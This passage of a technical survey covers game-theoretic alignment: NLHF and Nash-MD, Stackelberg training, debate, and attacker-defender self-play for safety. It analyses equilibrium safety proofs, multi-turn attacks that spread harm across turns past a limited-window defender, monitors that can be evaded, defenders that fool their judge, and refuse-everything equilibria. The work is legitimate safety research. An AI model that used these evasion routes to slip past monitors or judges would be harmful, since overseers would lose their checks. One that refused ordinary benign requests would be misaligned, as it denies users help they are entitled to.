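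In experiments with Alpaca and LLaMA-2 models on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, this training improved both the policy and the reward model over standard methods that used the same amount of human preference data. Its main weakness is the assumption that golden answers are always better. If the policy produced a better answer than the human one, the reward model would learn to give it a lower score. If the policy learned to reproduce the golden answers exactly, the reward model could at best give both answers in those pairs the same score. The policy is therefore trained toward the golden answers and, to some extent, limited by their quality. The prompts come from a fixed collection, so the reward model can hold the policy to a high standard but doesn't find new ways to attack it.

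### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

Formenti and colleagues turn the usual arrangement around. They use two language models to attack the preference models, hoping to find comparisons that people should label. The leader writes an answer y to a prompt, and the follower reads it and writes an alternative y′. Each of the five preference models then estimates the probability that y is better. The players' payoffs depend on the variance of those five estimates:

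min over π, max over ω: E[ Var(x,y,y′) ], with y from π(y|x) and y′ from ω(y′|x,y)

The follower ω is trained to produce alternatives on which the preference models disagree, and the leader π is trained to produce answers that make such disagreement hard to create. With a KL penalty on each player, the game has a unique equilibrium, where the follower's policy has the same form as the RLHF optimum but with the variance across the preference models as its reward.

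When Formenti and colleagues held the leader fixed and trained only the follower, the follower did worse on all four overall measures of a test of following instructions. They suggest that a follower can exploit peculiarities of an unchanging leader instead of writing useful answers. The adaptive leader was also a reasonable assistant, although its payoff contained no reward for pleasing anyone. Its answers won 54.9% of comparisons with those of a policy trained by Nash learning from human feedback, as judged by the substitute for human preference.

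To test the search itself, Formenti and colleagues compared the trained pair of models with the original pair on new prompts. They flagged any comparison whose variance would have ranked in the top tenth for the original pair. A comparison counts as an error if the five models' average prediction favours the wrong answer.

| Share of all comparisons | Original pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10.0% | 33.7% |
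| Flagged and an error | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| An error, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Formenti and colleagues emphasise that the trained pair produced more than twice as many flagged errors as the original pair, but they acknowledge that the original pair made the preference models err more often overall. About 30% of the trained pair's flagged comparisons were errors, while the figures in the table imply roughly 44% for the original pair. Even labelling the original pair's comparisons at random would have found an error 34% of the time. Labelling comparisons costs far more than generating them, so on this evidence training the pair was not worthwhile as a way to find as many errors as possible per label.

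The two pairs are closer on serious errors, meaning those where the correct answer had more than an 80% chance of being preferred. Flagged errors of this kind made up 7.0% of the trained pair's comparisons and 2.6% of the original pair's, or about 22% and 26% of their flagged comparisons. The experiments used small models, and Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the errors they found would make the preference models more reliable.

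### Debate

In debate, two models argue for competing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner, so the game is zero-sum. Debate is meant to help the judge decide questions it couldn't answer alone, because each debater gains by exposing mistakes in the other's case. But debaters trained on the verdicts learn whatever persuades the judge, which favours true answers only if false arguments are harder to defend than to expose. If the game assigns the sides and one answer is correct, half of the speeches in training come from a model rewarded for successfully defending the wrong answer. The debate methods that Cai and colleagues survey mostly avoid this problem by having models criticise one another's answers after training, which can improve reasoning and factual accuracy without retraining. A judging error then spoils one answer but doesn't change what the models learn.

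## What changes when two policies compete over which answer is preferred?

The best-known game between two policies is Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), in which each policy's payoff is the probability that people would prefer its answer to the other's. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed this game as an alternative to maximising a reward.

The preference model estimates P(y over y′), the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y. Developers train it by ordinary supervised learning on pairs that people have compared, and can start from a language model that they simply ask which answer is better. The method doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it does require the two probabilities for a pair to add up to one. The policy it looks for is

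π* = the policy that achieves max over π, min over π′: E[ P(y over y′) ]

with x drawn from D, y from π(y|x) and y′ from π′(y′|x). A rival could always copy π and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee itself more than half. The minimax theorem ensures that some policy guarantees exactly half. When both players use it, they are at a Nash equilibrium, and no rival policy beats it more than half the time.

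### A preference cycle

Suppose people compare three answers to a prompt. They prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. A reward model has to rank these answers in a single order. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B.

| Comparison | People's choices | Bradley-Terry prediction |
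|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The reward model reverses two of the three majority preferences. Munos and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each answer's average win rate against the answers in the data. A wins 65% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 35%, so the model ranks A above C and C above B, even though most people prefer C to A and B to C. A policy trained by RLHF without a KL penalty would then always answer A, and a rival that always answered C would beat it 60% of the time.

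The equilibrium policy plays A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 2/3. Its win rates against the three possible answers are

against A: 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.5

against B: 1/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5

against C: 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.5

A rival that mixes answers gets an average of these results, so it can't do better than half either. In a three-way cycle like this, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. C gets the largest share because B, the only answer that beats it, loses to A by the widest margin.

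The equilibrium policy isn't the best choice against every opponent. Against a rival that picks one of the three answers at random, always answering A wins 60% of the time, while the equilibrium policy wins 50%. As in the earlier example with two styles of attack, the policy with the better worst case does somewhat worse on average.

The reward model's ranking also depends on which pairs people compared. The fit puts A first if the data has no comparisons of A with C, B first if it has none of A with B, and C first if it has none of B with C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same problem in a similar cycle. A preference model learns about each pair separately, so in the ideal case the mix of pairs doesn't matter, although the model still has to extrapolate to pairs missing from the data. Munos and colleagues see a practical advantage when developers train in several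 rounds, because developers can keep adding comparisons to one preference model but have to relearn a reward model as the policy's answers change.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every individual's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. The majorities in the worked example are slightly too large to arise this way. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so if everyone were consistent, the three percentages would add up to at most 200%. They add up to 210%, so at least a tenth of the population must have circular preferences. Researchers have reported cycles both in human feedback and in comparisons by language models, but this doesn't establish how often cycles affect the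 answers that matter for safety.

### When the game and RLHF agree

If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and there is no KL penalty, the answer with the highest reward beats every other answer more than half the time, so RLHF and the game both select it.

Adding the penalty separates them. With a penalty on each player, the game has a single equilibrium, which Horwitz and colleagues write in a form equivalent to

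π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y over π*)/β ) / Z(x)

where P(y over π*) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from π* itself. This is the RLHF optimum with a win probability in place of the reward. Rewards can differ by any amount, but win probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a very large lead in reward counts for little more than a comfortable one.

In the first section's example, the reference model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time, and the refusal scores two points higher than complying. With β = 0.5, RLHF raises the refusal rate to 93%. A two-point lead means people prefer the refusal 88% of the time. With the same β, the game raises the refusal rate only to 35%, and the rate would reach 40% even if people always preferred the refusal. To get a similar rate to RLHF's from the game, developers would need a smaller penalty, such as β = 0.1, which brings the rate to 92%.

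With two answers, changing β can make RLHF and the game match. With more answers, they may rank the available policies differently. Munos and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0, 2.2 and 0.69 for three answers, in which the policy must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second. A strong KL penalty can impose nearly the same constraint. RLHF prefers a mixture of the first two answers, which earns an average reward of 0.73, to the third answer, which earns 0.69. But the game prefers the third answer because it beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. The rankings differ because the second answer's high reward raises the mixture's average a lot, while in the game it only makes a win more likely.

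Whether the game differs from standard RLHF depends on its payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, consider payoffs that are functions of P, the probability that answer y is preferred to answer y′. If the payoff is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), then under the Bradley-Terry model it equals the difference in reward, r(x,y) − r(x,y′). The opponent's answer only subtracts an amount that the player can't influence, so each player maximises its own reward and the game reduces to RLHF.

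### Reaching the equilibrium with one model

Training a policy against its latest version, the obvious way to find the equilibrium, can loop without reaching it. In the cycle, the best response to A is C, the best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A.

An old remedy, fictitious play, trains each new policy against an even mixture of all its predecessors. The mixture converges to the equilibrium, but the individual policies may not. If the policy is A for a sixth of training, B for a sixth and C for the rest, the average is exactly the equilibrium policy. But if training stops on B, the final policy loses to A 90% of the time. Using the average would mean keeping many versions, as with the populations of defenders described earlier. Averaging the versions' parameters takes fewer resources, but it only approximates averaging their output probabilities.

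Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods) so that the last policy converges. With η as the step size, each round works as follows:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference model to get an opponent: π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Calculate P(y over π̃_t), the chance that each possible answer beats one from this opponent.
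3. Start from the mixture and make the successful answers more likely: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · exp( η · P(y over π̃_t) ).

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to one. The mixture averages the log-probabilities of the current policy and the reference model, which gives a single policy somewhere between them. Only those two models need to be in memory.

Munos and colleagues prove that every round satisfies

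KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The first term shrinks the distance to the equilibrium, while the second is the error from taking a finite step. If the steps get smaller at the right rate, the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, it takes about 80,000 rounds to guarantee a distance of at most 0.01, though actual convergence may be faster. The proof assumes exact win rates and treats the policy as a table with a separate probability for each answer, but neither condition holds for a language model.

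The penalty also changes the equilibrium that training converges to. In the cycle, with a reference model that gives each answer equally often and β = 0.1, the policy at the penalised equilibrium answers A 39% of the time, B 13% and C 48%. A rival that always answered C would beat this policy 53% of the time. A smaller β would bring the policy closer to the original equilibrium but weaken the convergence guarantee.

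For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact calculation with samples. The current policy writes one answer, the mixture writes another, and the preference model compares them. The policy's reward is its probability of winning minus one half, along with the usual KL penalty. They sample from the mixture one token at a time by averaging the two models' scores for the next token. This produces a slightly different distribution from the one in the theorem, and they left the effect of that difference for later work.

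Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising Reddit posts, with a larger language model comparing the summaries. They set the weight of the reference model in the mixture directly. With a weight of 0.125, Nash-MD's summaries won 59.8% of comparisons with those of an RLHF model. Pure self-play, with a weight of 0, won 48.9%. A policy trained against the fixed starting model won only 14.8%, so a policy that learned to beat a weak, unchanging opponent did badly against a better one. Munos and colleagues caution that these results don't show that NLHF is better, since RLHF used a reward model and NLHF a preference model, and the quality of those models also affects the outcome.

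Cai and colleagues list several later methods whose guarantees cover only the average of the policies, and others whose last policy converges, including INPO, COMAL and magnetic preference optimisation. They also describe the duality gap, which measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the best payoff any rival can get against the policy minus the policy's own worst payoff. In the cycle without a penalty, always answering A has a gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the equilibrium policy has a gap of zero. Computing the gap for a language model is much harder, because it requires finding the strongest possible rival.

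### Letting one policy answer second

A policy that randomises among answers can be awkward to use because the same question may get a different answer each time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* avoids this by having its policies take turns, with the Follower trying to improve on the Leader's finished answer.

In the example cycle, the Follower responds to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. The Leader therefore wins 40% of the time with A or C and only 10% with B, so it can settle on either A or C. The 40% it can guarantee is less than the 50% available when the policies answer simultaneously, because the Follower sees the Leader's answer before choosing its own.

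The Follower is also useful after training. Suppose the population is split equally between the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A user who likes A best and asks the simultaneous game's equilibrium policy for three answers has a 70% chance of seeing A. If the Leader answers once and the Follower then improves on the latest answer twice, the three answers include A, B and C, so the user is certain to see A.

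In practice, one language model plays both roles and is told to improve the previous answer when it acts as the Follower. Training updates both roles together, with larger steps for the Follower so that it can keep up with the Leader. In a test with a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the Leader and a Nash-MD model were almost exactly tied, and each won about 61% of comparisons with an RLHF model. The Follower won 59% against Nash-MD and 60.5% against its own Leader's answers. The Follower had a draft to improve, so these results don't show that taking turns makes a better first answer.

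Asking the RLHF model to improve its own answers was less effective than using the trained Follower to revise them. The preference model ranked the RLHF model's revisions above its original answers only 40% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the Follower's revisions.

Results were mixed for models with eight billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark meant to approximate human comparisons, the starting model had a length-corrected win rate of 8.8%. The Leader reached 35.0% and the Follower 44.6%, compared with 33.4% for a DPO model trained from the same starting model and prompts. But on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the DPO model scored 75.2%, the Leader 71.7% and the Follower 61.9%. Even before training, the starting model's score dropped from 67.5% to 59.9% when it acted as the Follower, perhaps because of the longer context. The method's convergence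 guarantee covers the average of the policies during training, not the last one.

### When people disagree

A policy that wins half its comparisons may still serve many users badly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average satisfaction each training method can lose. They assume that every user assigns each answer a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(k · (u(y) − u(y′))). With a larger k, users choose more consistently. Each user follows a Bradley-Terry model, but their utilities differ, so there may be no single set of rewards that fits the whole population.

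The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited data. The obstacle is that comparisons reveal which answer people prefer but only roughly how much they care. Suppose a small minority values one answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority is almost indifferent but slightly dislikes that answer. The right balance of the two groups makes every comparison come out at 50%, so the data can't show that one answer would produce much more satisfaction than the others.

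NLHF achieves this lower bound exactly, because its equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with every other allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. A policy with very low average utility could not do that. With k = 5, for example, a user chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so NLHF guarantees at least 39% of the best achievable average utility.

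For RLHF without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues can guarantee only the square of this bound, about 6.4 for k = 5, which ensures 16% of the best average utility. They also prove that its worst case is strictly worse than NLHF's. With a KL limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with k when most of the training comparisons involve an answer that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rarer ones between answers the policy can choose, and may rank a much worse answer first.

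These results favour the game, but they compare worst cases. The exponential loss occurs only when the comparison data are very unlike the reference model's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, as they roughly do when developers collect comparisons on the current policy. The 39% guarantee is also fairly weak.

Without a KL limit, RLHF and NLHF each correspond to a voting rule. RLHF chooses the winner under the Borda rule, which ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, and NLHF is equivalent to maximal lotteries. If one answer beats every other by majority, NLHF always chooses it, a property called Condorcet consistency. If there is no such answer, NLHF chooses only from the smallest group whose members all beat every answer outside it, a property called Smith consistency. RLHF does not guarantee either property.

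Shi and colleagues work out which payoffs preserve these properties. For Condorcet consistency, the payoff must be lower than that of a tie for every losing probability, and at least as high as that of a tie for every winning one. If the payoff has no sudden jump at a tie, Smith consistency also requires one player's gain relative to a tie to equal the other's loss. The exact size of the payoff doesn't matter, so a preference model can be wrong about the margins as long as it gets the majorities right. But several preference models in use don't ensure that P(y over y′) and P(y′ over y) add up to one, for instance because they favour whichever answer comes first, and this can break Smith consistency. Developers could prevent this by scoring each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

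The payoff still affects the mixture inside a cycle. In the worked example, using log-odds raises C's share from 67% to 73%. Counting every majority equally, however narrow, gives each answer a third. Neither property determines which mixture is right.

A Smith-consistent policy can also fail to represent everyone. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium policy without a penalty always gives that answer, and the other 40% never get the one they want. Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoff can't solve this in general. No payoff that is a smooth function of the preference probabilities can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy reflecting the full range of preferences, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

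### Rival answers are not hostile prompts

This game has no attacker. A rival can win only by writing an answer that the preference model favours, so the equilibrium is robust to rival answers under that preference model, but not necessarily to hostile prompts. As in RLHF, disguised harmful requests affect training only if D contains them, and even then the policy learns to refuse them only if the preference model prefers refusals.

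Horwitz and colleagues try to make the game more sensitive to rare failures without adding an attacker. Suppose one answer wins 50% of the time against everything the opponent might say, and another wins 90% against half of the opponent's answers and 10% against the rest. The two answers are equally good in the ordinary game. A risk-sensitive game could instead score each answer by its average win rate against the worst half of the opponent's answers, which is 50% for the first and 10% for the second. With this change, the players' payoffs usually no longer add up to a constant. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is still symmetric for a broad family of risk measures, so developers can train one policy against itself rather than train two.

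Their main method applies this caution to the opponent's answers, not to the prompts. Giving difficult prompts more weight would change how training proceeds but not the ideal answer to any prompt, for the same reason that the attacker's choice of prompts didn't change the ideal defender in the separation argument.

Horwitz and colleagues trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. In their tests, an answer won only if a language model preferred it to the opponent's and a second model rated it safer. The table gives win rates on the worst eighth of the prompts for the ordinary game and the best-performing risk-sensitive version.

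| Test prompts | Ordinary game | Risk-sensitive game |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 27.1% ± 12.3 | 37.1% ± 9.5 |
| Safety and helpfulness in conflict | 33.8% ± 9.7 | 40.3% ± 8.9 |
| Severe harm | 57.2% ± 5.7 | 60.9% ± 4.8 |
| Mild harm | 50.8% ± 7.0 | 53.6% ± 7.1 |

The improvement appears in all four sets, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and with 100 samples the worst eighth contains only about a dozen. The choice of risk measure also matters. On the worst quarter of the mild-harm prompts, the other four risk-sensitive versions all did slightly worse than the ordinary game. The hardest prompts here are also only the hardest in a fixed test set, whereas an attacker could keep writing new ones.

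## Does reaching equilibrium guarantee a safe model?

According to a theorem in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends. The RLHF objective gives no such guarantee, because it doesn't depend on the policy's answers to prompts outside the training distribution D.

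### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a simplified game without seeds. The attacker sends a prompt x, the defender answers with y, and the judge gives a reward r(x,y) between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker to lower. An unsafe answer scores −1. A safe answer scores at least 0, and more if it is also helpful. Write V(ρ,π) for the expected reward when attacker ρ plays defender π. The proof is by contradiction:

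1. Suppose (ρ*, π*) is a Nash equilibrium, but π* gives an unsafe answer to some prompt x₀, so that r(x₀, π*(x₀)) = −1.
2. An attacker that sent only x₀ would bring the defender's expected reward down to −1.
3. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so it must already be doing at least this well: V(ρ*, π*) ≤ −1.
4. A defender that refused every prompt would always be safe, so its expected reward against ρ* would be at least 0.
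5. The defender could therefore gain at least 1 by switching to refusal. This contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium, so there is no such x₀.

The argument holds even if the attacker never sends x₀. A Nash equilibrium usually puts few constraints on responses to moves that nobody makes. Here, though, the attacker can send any prompt and gains whatever the defender loses, so it would switch to any prompt that left the defender worse off than the ones it already sends.

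### What the proof assumes

The argument rests on four assumptions: refusing always scores at least 0, the attacker can send any prompt, the judge is right, and the equilibrium is exact.

Refusals must score at least 0 and unsafe answers below 0, which depends on the sizes of the harm reward h and the refusal reward f. In Self-RedTeam's training reward, refusing earns h + f on a harmful prompt and h − f on a benign one, so the first condition requires h to be at least as large as f. A harmful answer to a prompt that the classifier labels benign scores f − h, so the second condition requires h to be larger than f. If the two are equal, this answer scores 0 and counts as safe under the theorem. For MAGIC, the method with separate models, Wen and colleagues set h to 1 and f to 0.5. This satisfies both conditions, because every answer that the judge considers harmless scores at least 0.5 and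 every harmful one at most −0.5.

The judge has to be right because "safe" in the theorem means only that r is at least 0. A defender that has learned to write harmful answers in a style the judge misses can still meet that definition.

Liu and colleagues describe their result as a property of an equilibrium. They do not guarantee that training will reach one, and they acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice. They treat the extra rewards for format and faithfulness as rules of the game, and argue that the theorem therefore applies unchanged. The rules also require that the attacker remain able to write benign prompts and that the defender not refuse benign requests. Penalties stand in for these rules. As their weight grows without limit, the penalised game becomes the constrained game, and for a large finite weight, the solution of the penalised game is close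 to an equilibrium of the constrained one.

The proof must be changed to fit this constrained game, because both strategy changes it relies on can break the rules. A defender that refuses everything also refuses benign requests, and an attacker that sends only x₀ ignores its seeds. A narrower version still works. Suppose the attacker must send a faithful rewriting of each seed, and some rewriting of a harmful seed draws an unsafe answer. At equilibrium the attacker uses that rewriting, or one equally bad for the defender, whenever the seed comes up. The defender would then gain by refusing those prompts, which the rules allow because they are harmful. For benign seeds, the same argument works if every prompt has a harmless answer that the rules allow.

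The repaired guarantee covers faithful rewritings of the seeds in the training data, not every possible prompt.

### When the defender's answers vary

The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. Wen and colleagues point out that for a defender that samples, the proof shows only that the expected reward on each prompt is at least 0.

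If safe answers to a prompt score 0.5 and unsafe ones −1, a defender that fails 10% of the time has an expected reward of

0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.35

This can happen at an actual equilibrium. Imagine a game with only two prompts:

| Prompt | Best possible reward | What the defender does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a plainly harmful request | 0, by refusing | Always refuses | 0 |
| B, a request with a useful safe answer | 0.5, by giving that answer | Answers safely 90% of the time | 0.35 |

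The attacker always sends A. It has no reason to switch to B, because that would raise the defender's reward from 0 to 0.35. The defender never receives B, so it gains nothing by correcting its behaviour there. Neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone, yet someone who sent B ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The attacker would have no reason to switch unless the failure rate on B exceeded one third.

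The gap exists because the reward also includes helpfulness, so good answers can make up for harmful ones. On a prompt like A, where no safe answer scores above 0, the expected reward can reach 0 only if every answer is safe.

### Requiring the best answer to every prompt

Wen and colleagues close this gap with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires an optimal response to every prompt. If every prompt has a refusal or other safe reply with a reward of at least 0, their theorem guarantees that every answer the defender could give, however rarely, also earns a reward of at least 0.

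To prove this, fix a prompt x and let M be the highest reward that any answer to it can earn. A defender's expected reward is an average over the answers it gives, so it can't exceed M, and the defender can reach M by always giving the best answer. An optimal defender must therefore earn M. If it gave an answer worth less than M with positive probability, its average would fall below M, so it gives only answers worth exactly M. Since the safe reply is available, M is at least 0. The proof also requires that some answer attains the maximum, which is always true if the number of possible answers is finite. In the example, the defender now has to answer B safely every time.

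The attacker plays no part in this proof. The theorem assumes that the defender answers every prompt optimally and concludes that those answers are safe. As in the separation argument of Paulus and colleagues, a policy trained alone with the same reward and no KL penalty would also be safe if it were optimal on every prompt. The zero-sum theorem is weaker, but it derives safety on unsent prompts from the attacker's incentives, while the subgame-perfect version builds that safety into the definition of the solution.

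Training may not produce such a defender. Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, so they approximate it by alternating between the players every 15 steps and stop at step 200.

A KL penalty also weakens what an exact equilibrium guarantees, because the optimal defender still gives some probability to every answer that the reference model might give, including harmful ones. Suppose the reward is 1 higher for a safe deflection than for compliance, and β = 0.1. If the reference model complies with a disguised request 99% of the time and deflects otherwise, the defender at equilibrium still complies about 0.4% of the time. If the reference model complies 99.99% of the time, the defender complies 31% of the time. With the same rewards and Self-RedTeam's smaller penalty, β = 0.01, the defender's compliance rate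 is practically zero in both cases. MAGIC avoids the problem in its experiments by setting the KL penalty's weight to zero.

### Close to an equilibrium

Real training stops short of equilibrium. The two switches in the zero-sum proof also give a bound for this case, though the bound is derived here and is not a published theorem. Suppose that neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy, and let V be the defender's current expected reward.

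Refusing everything would earn the defender at least 0. Since it can't gain more than ε by switching, V is at least −ε. The attacker could send only some prompt x, which would change the defender's expected reward to E[r(x,y)]. Since the attacker can't gain more than ε either,

E[ r(x,y) ] ≥ V − ε ≥ −2ε for every prompt x

If safe answers score 0 and unsafe ones −1, the expected reward is minus the failure rate, so the defender fails at most 2ε of the time on any prompt, or 10% when ε = 0.05. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If the defender fails 5% of the time on the prompt the attacker sends and 10% on another, each player could gain exactly 0.05 by changing strategy.

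If safe answers score 0.5 instead, helpfulness again compensates for harm. With a failure rate of q, the expected reward is then 0.5(1 − q) − q, and with ε = 0.05 the bound allows q to reach 40%.

The bound weakens further when the attacker has to keep to its seeds, because a successful attack on one seed then raises its average score very little. Suppose the scores are again 0 and −1, and the attacker uses prompts that always work on 5% of the seeds but has overlooked equally good ones for another 5%. The defender could gain 0.05 by refusing the prompts it now answers, and the attacker could gain 0.05 by finding the ones it missed. Both gains are within ε = 0.05, yet a tenth of the seeds have a rewriting that always succeeds. In general, when the attacker is restricted to its seeds, the bound of 2ε applies only to the average over seeds of the failure rate on each seed's worst rewriting.

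ε is hard to measure. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training, and they see this as a sign that training reached the safe region the theory predicts. A low failure rate against the current attacker means the defender has little to gain by refusing more, but it doesn't limit how much a better attacker could gain. To measure that, developers would have to find the strongest possible attack on the finished defender. If they could do so, they could check the defender's safety directly and would have little need for the theorem.

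A reward that is not exactly zero-sum adds to the error. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues train on multi-turn conversations and split their reward into a zero-sum part and a part that both players share. The shared part is 0 when an attack succeeds, 0.1 for partial success, −0.15 when the defender refuses a real attack, and −0.5 when the attacker fails to pose a real threat. They report a spread of 0.5 between the highest and lowest values, although these figures give 0.6. They prove that an ε-equilibrium of the full game is an equilibrium of the zero-sum part to within ε plus the spread. If payoffs ran from −1 to 0, an error of even 0.5 would allow the defender to fail every time. Their payoffs cover a wider range, so the result isn't vacuous, but it describes the reward's structure and doesn't guarantee safety.

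### Refusing everything can be an equilibrium

Even an exact equilibrium may produce a useless model. *Reflections and Fragments* considers a game that scores only harm, in which the defender gets −1 if a malicious user's conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise. A defender that refuses everything always gets 0, assuming that refusals alone can't cause harm. No defender can get more than 0, and the attacker gets 0 whatever it does, so neither has a reason to change. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that refusing everything is an equilibrium with any attacker, even one that has never learned to attack.

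Rewarding helpfulness doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the earlier paper *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues study the game from the zero-sum theorem, where helpful answers to benign prompts score above 0 and refusals always score 0. They find one equilibrium where the defender refuses everything and another where it gives the best safe answer to every prompt. In both, the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer can score above 0, so the defender earns 0 and can't improve. The attacker has no reason to send other prompts, because a refusal would still score 0 and a good answer to a benign prompt would score higher. The defender's payoff then doesn't depend on how it treats ordinary users, so it is the same for both defenders.

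This criticism applies more to the theorem's reward than to the one Self-RedTeam uses in training. In the training reward, refusing a benign prompt earns the defender less than refusing a harmful one. An attacker facing a defender that always refused would therefore send benign prompts, and the defender would gain 2f by answering them. So refusing everything is not an equilibrium of that game, as long as the defender can recognise benign prompts. The benign seeds also discourage blanket refusal, because they make the attacker write benign prompts even when harmful ones would earn it more.

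A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the defender to give the highest-scoring answer to every prompt, including benign prompts that the attacker never sends. This rules out blanket refusal if useful answers score higher than refusals. It doesn't rule out blanket refusal in the harm-only game, because refusals and all other safe answers score 0.

A KL penalty also helps prevent over-refusal, even in the harm-only game. With the penalty, the optimal defender lowers the probability of harmful answers but keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for safe ones. If the reference model answers benign requests, so does this defender. Removing the penalty removes this protection. MAGIC has no KL penalty in practice, and the main Qwen experiment in *Reflections and Fragments* removed it after 40 of 65 steps. Both methods therefore have to prevent over-refusal mainly through benign training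 examples and rewards for answering them.

### Harm spread over several turns

The theorems so far apply to one prompt and one answer at a time. A defender could satisfy both safety theorems on every turn and still contribute to harm, because a conversation can be harmful even if each answer in it would be harmless alone.

*Reflections and Fragments* examines how much of a conversation the defender must remember to prevent this. Suppose the defender sees only the last k prompts of an N-turn conversation, where k is smaller than N. La Malfa and colleagues construct two conversations with different opening prompts and identical prompts after that. A substantive answer at the final turn completes the harm in the malicious conversation, but in the benign one the user needs an answer at that turn and gets no benefit from a refusal.

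By the final turn, the opening prompt is no longer in the defender's window, so the window contains the same text in both conversations. The defender can then guarantee zero harm only by always refusing, which makes it useless to the benign user. The same construction works for any window shorter than the conversation, so no defender with a fixed window can always be both safe and useful.

The window in this proof contains only the user's prompts. La Malfa and colleagues exclude the defender's own replies because the defender could store information in them and so remember everything. The theorem doesn't apply to a chatbot that reads the complete conversation. It applies when software cuts off older messages, and the same problem arises if a summary of those messages leaves out the detail that matters.

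The alternative to a fixed window is a running record, which the paper calls a watchman. After each message, the watchman updates a compact state and passes it to the defender. The state must preserve enough information to tell whether a substantive answer now could lead to harm, even if the defender refused everything afterwards. The defender refuses if it could and answers otherwise.

This rule prevents all harm. The watchman marks a turn as safe only if no conversation with a substantive answer there and refusals afterwards can end in harm. In any finished conversation, the defender's last substantive answer came at a turn marked safe and was followed only by refusals, so the conversation ends without harm. If the defender never gave a substantive answer, the conversation is safe by the assumption that refusals alone are harmless. The defender is also useful, provided that benign users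 need answers only at safe moments and that a single answer can serve all the benign users whom the watchman cannot tell apart.

An exact monitor may need 2^m states to keep track of m relevant pieces of information. With 20 pieces, that is about a million states, but recording the current one takes only 20 bits. Recognising a dangerous combination can be much harder. If the monitor can only query a black box about one combination at a time, and the answers follow no pattern, it may have to check all 2^m combinations to find out whether any is harmful. But if adding information can never make a harmful combination harmless, checking all the pieces together once is enough.

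Even when it is easy on average to learn which combination is dangerous, the defender can still be vulnerable. La Malfa and colleagues describe a monitor that marks every conversation as safe. Its error rate can be arbitrarily low if harmful conversations are rare enough in the test data, but an attacker who chooses a harmful conversation succeeds every time.

A guarantee against the worst case can also require many false alarms. Suppose one unknown combination of 5 items out of 20 is dangerous, and the developers have seen ten labelled conversations with at most 10 of the items in each. By one of the paper's bounds, a monitor that is certain to flag the dangerous combination must also wrongly flag, on average, at least 67% of all possible combinations. More labelled conversations, or conversations containing more of the items, would lower this figure.

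### Maximising helpfulness subject to zero failure

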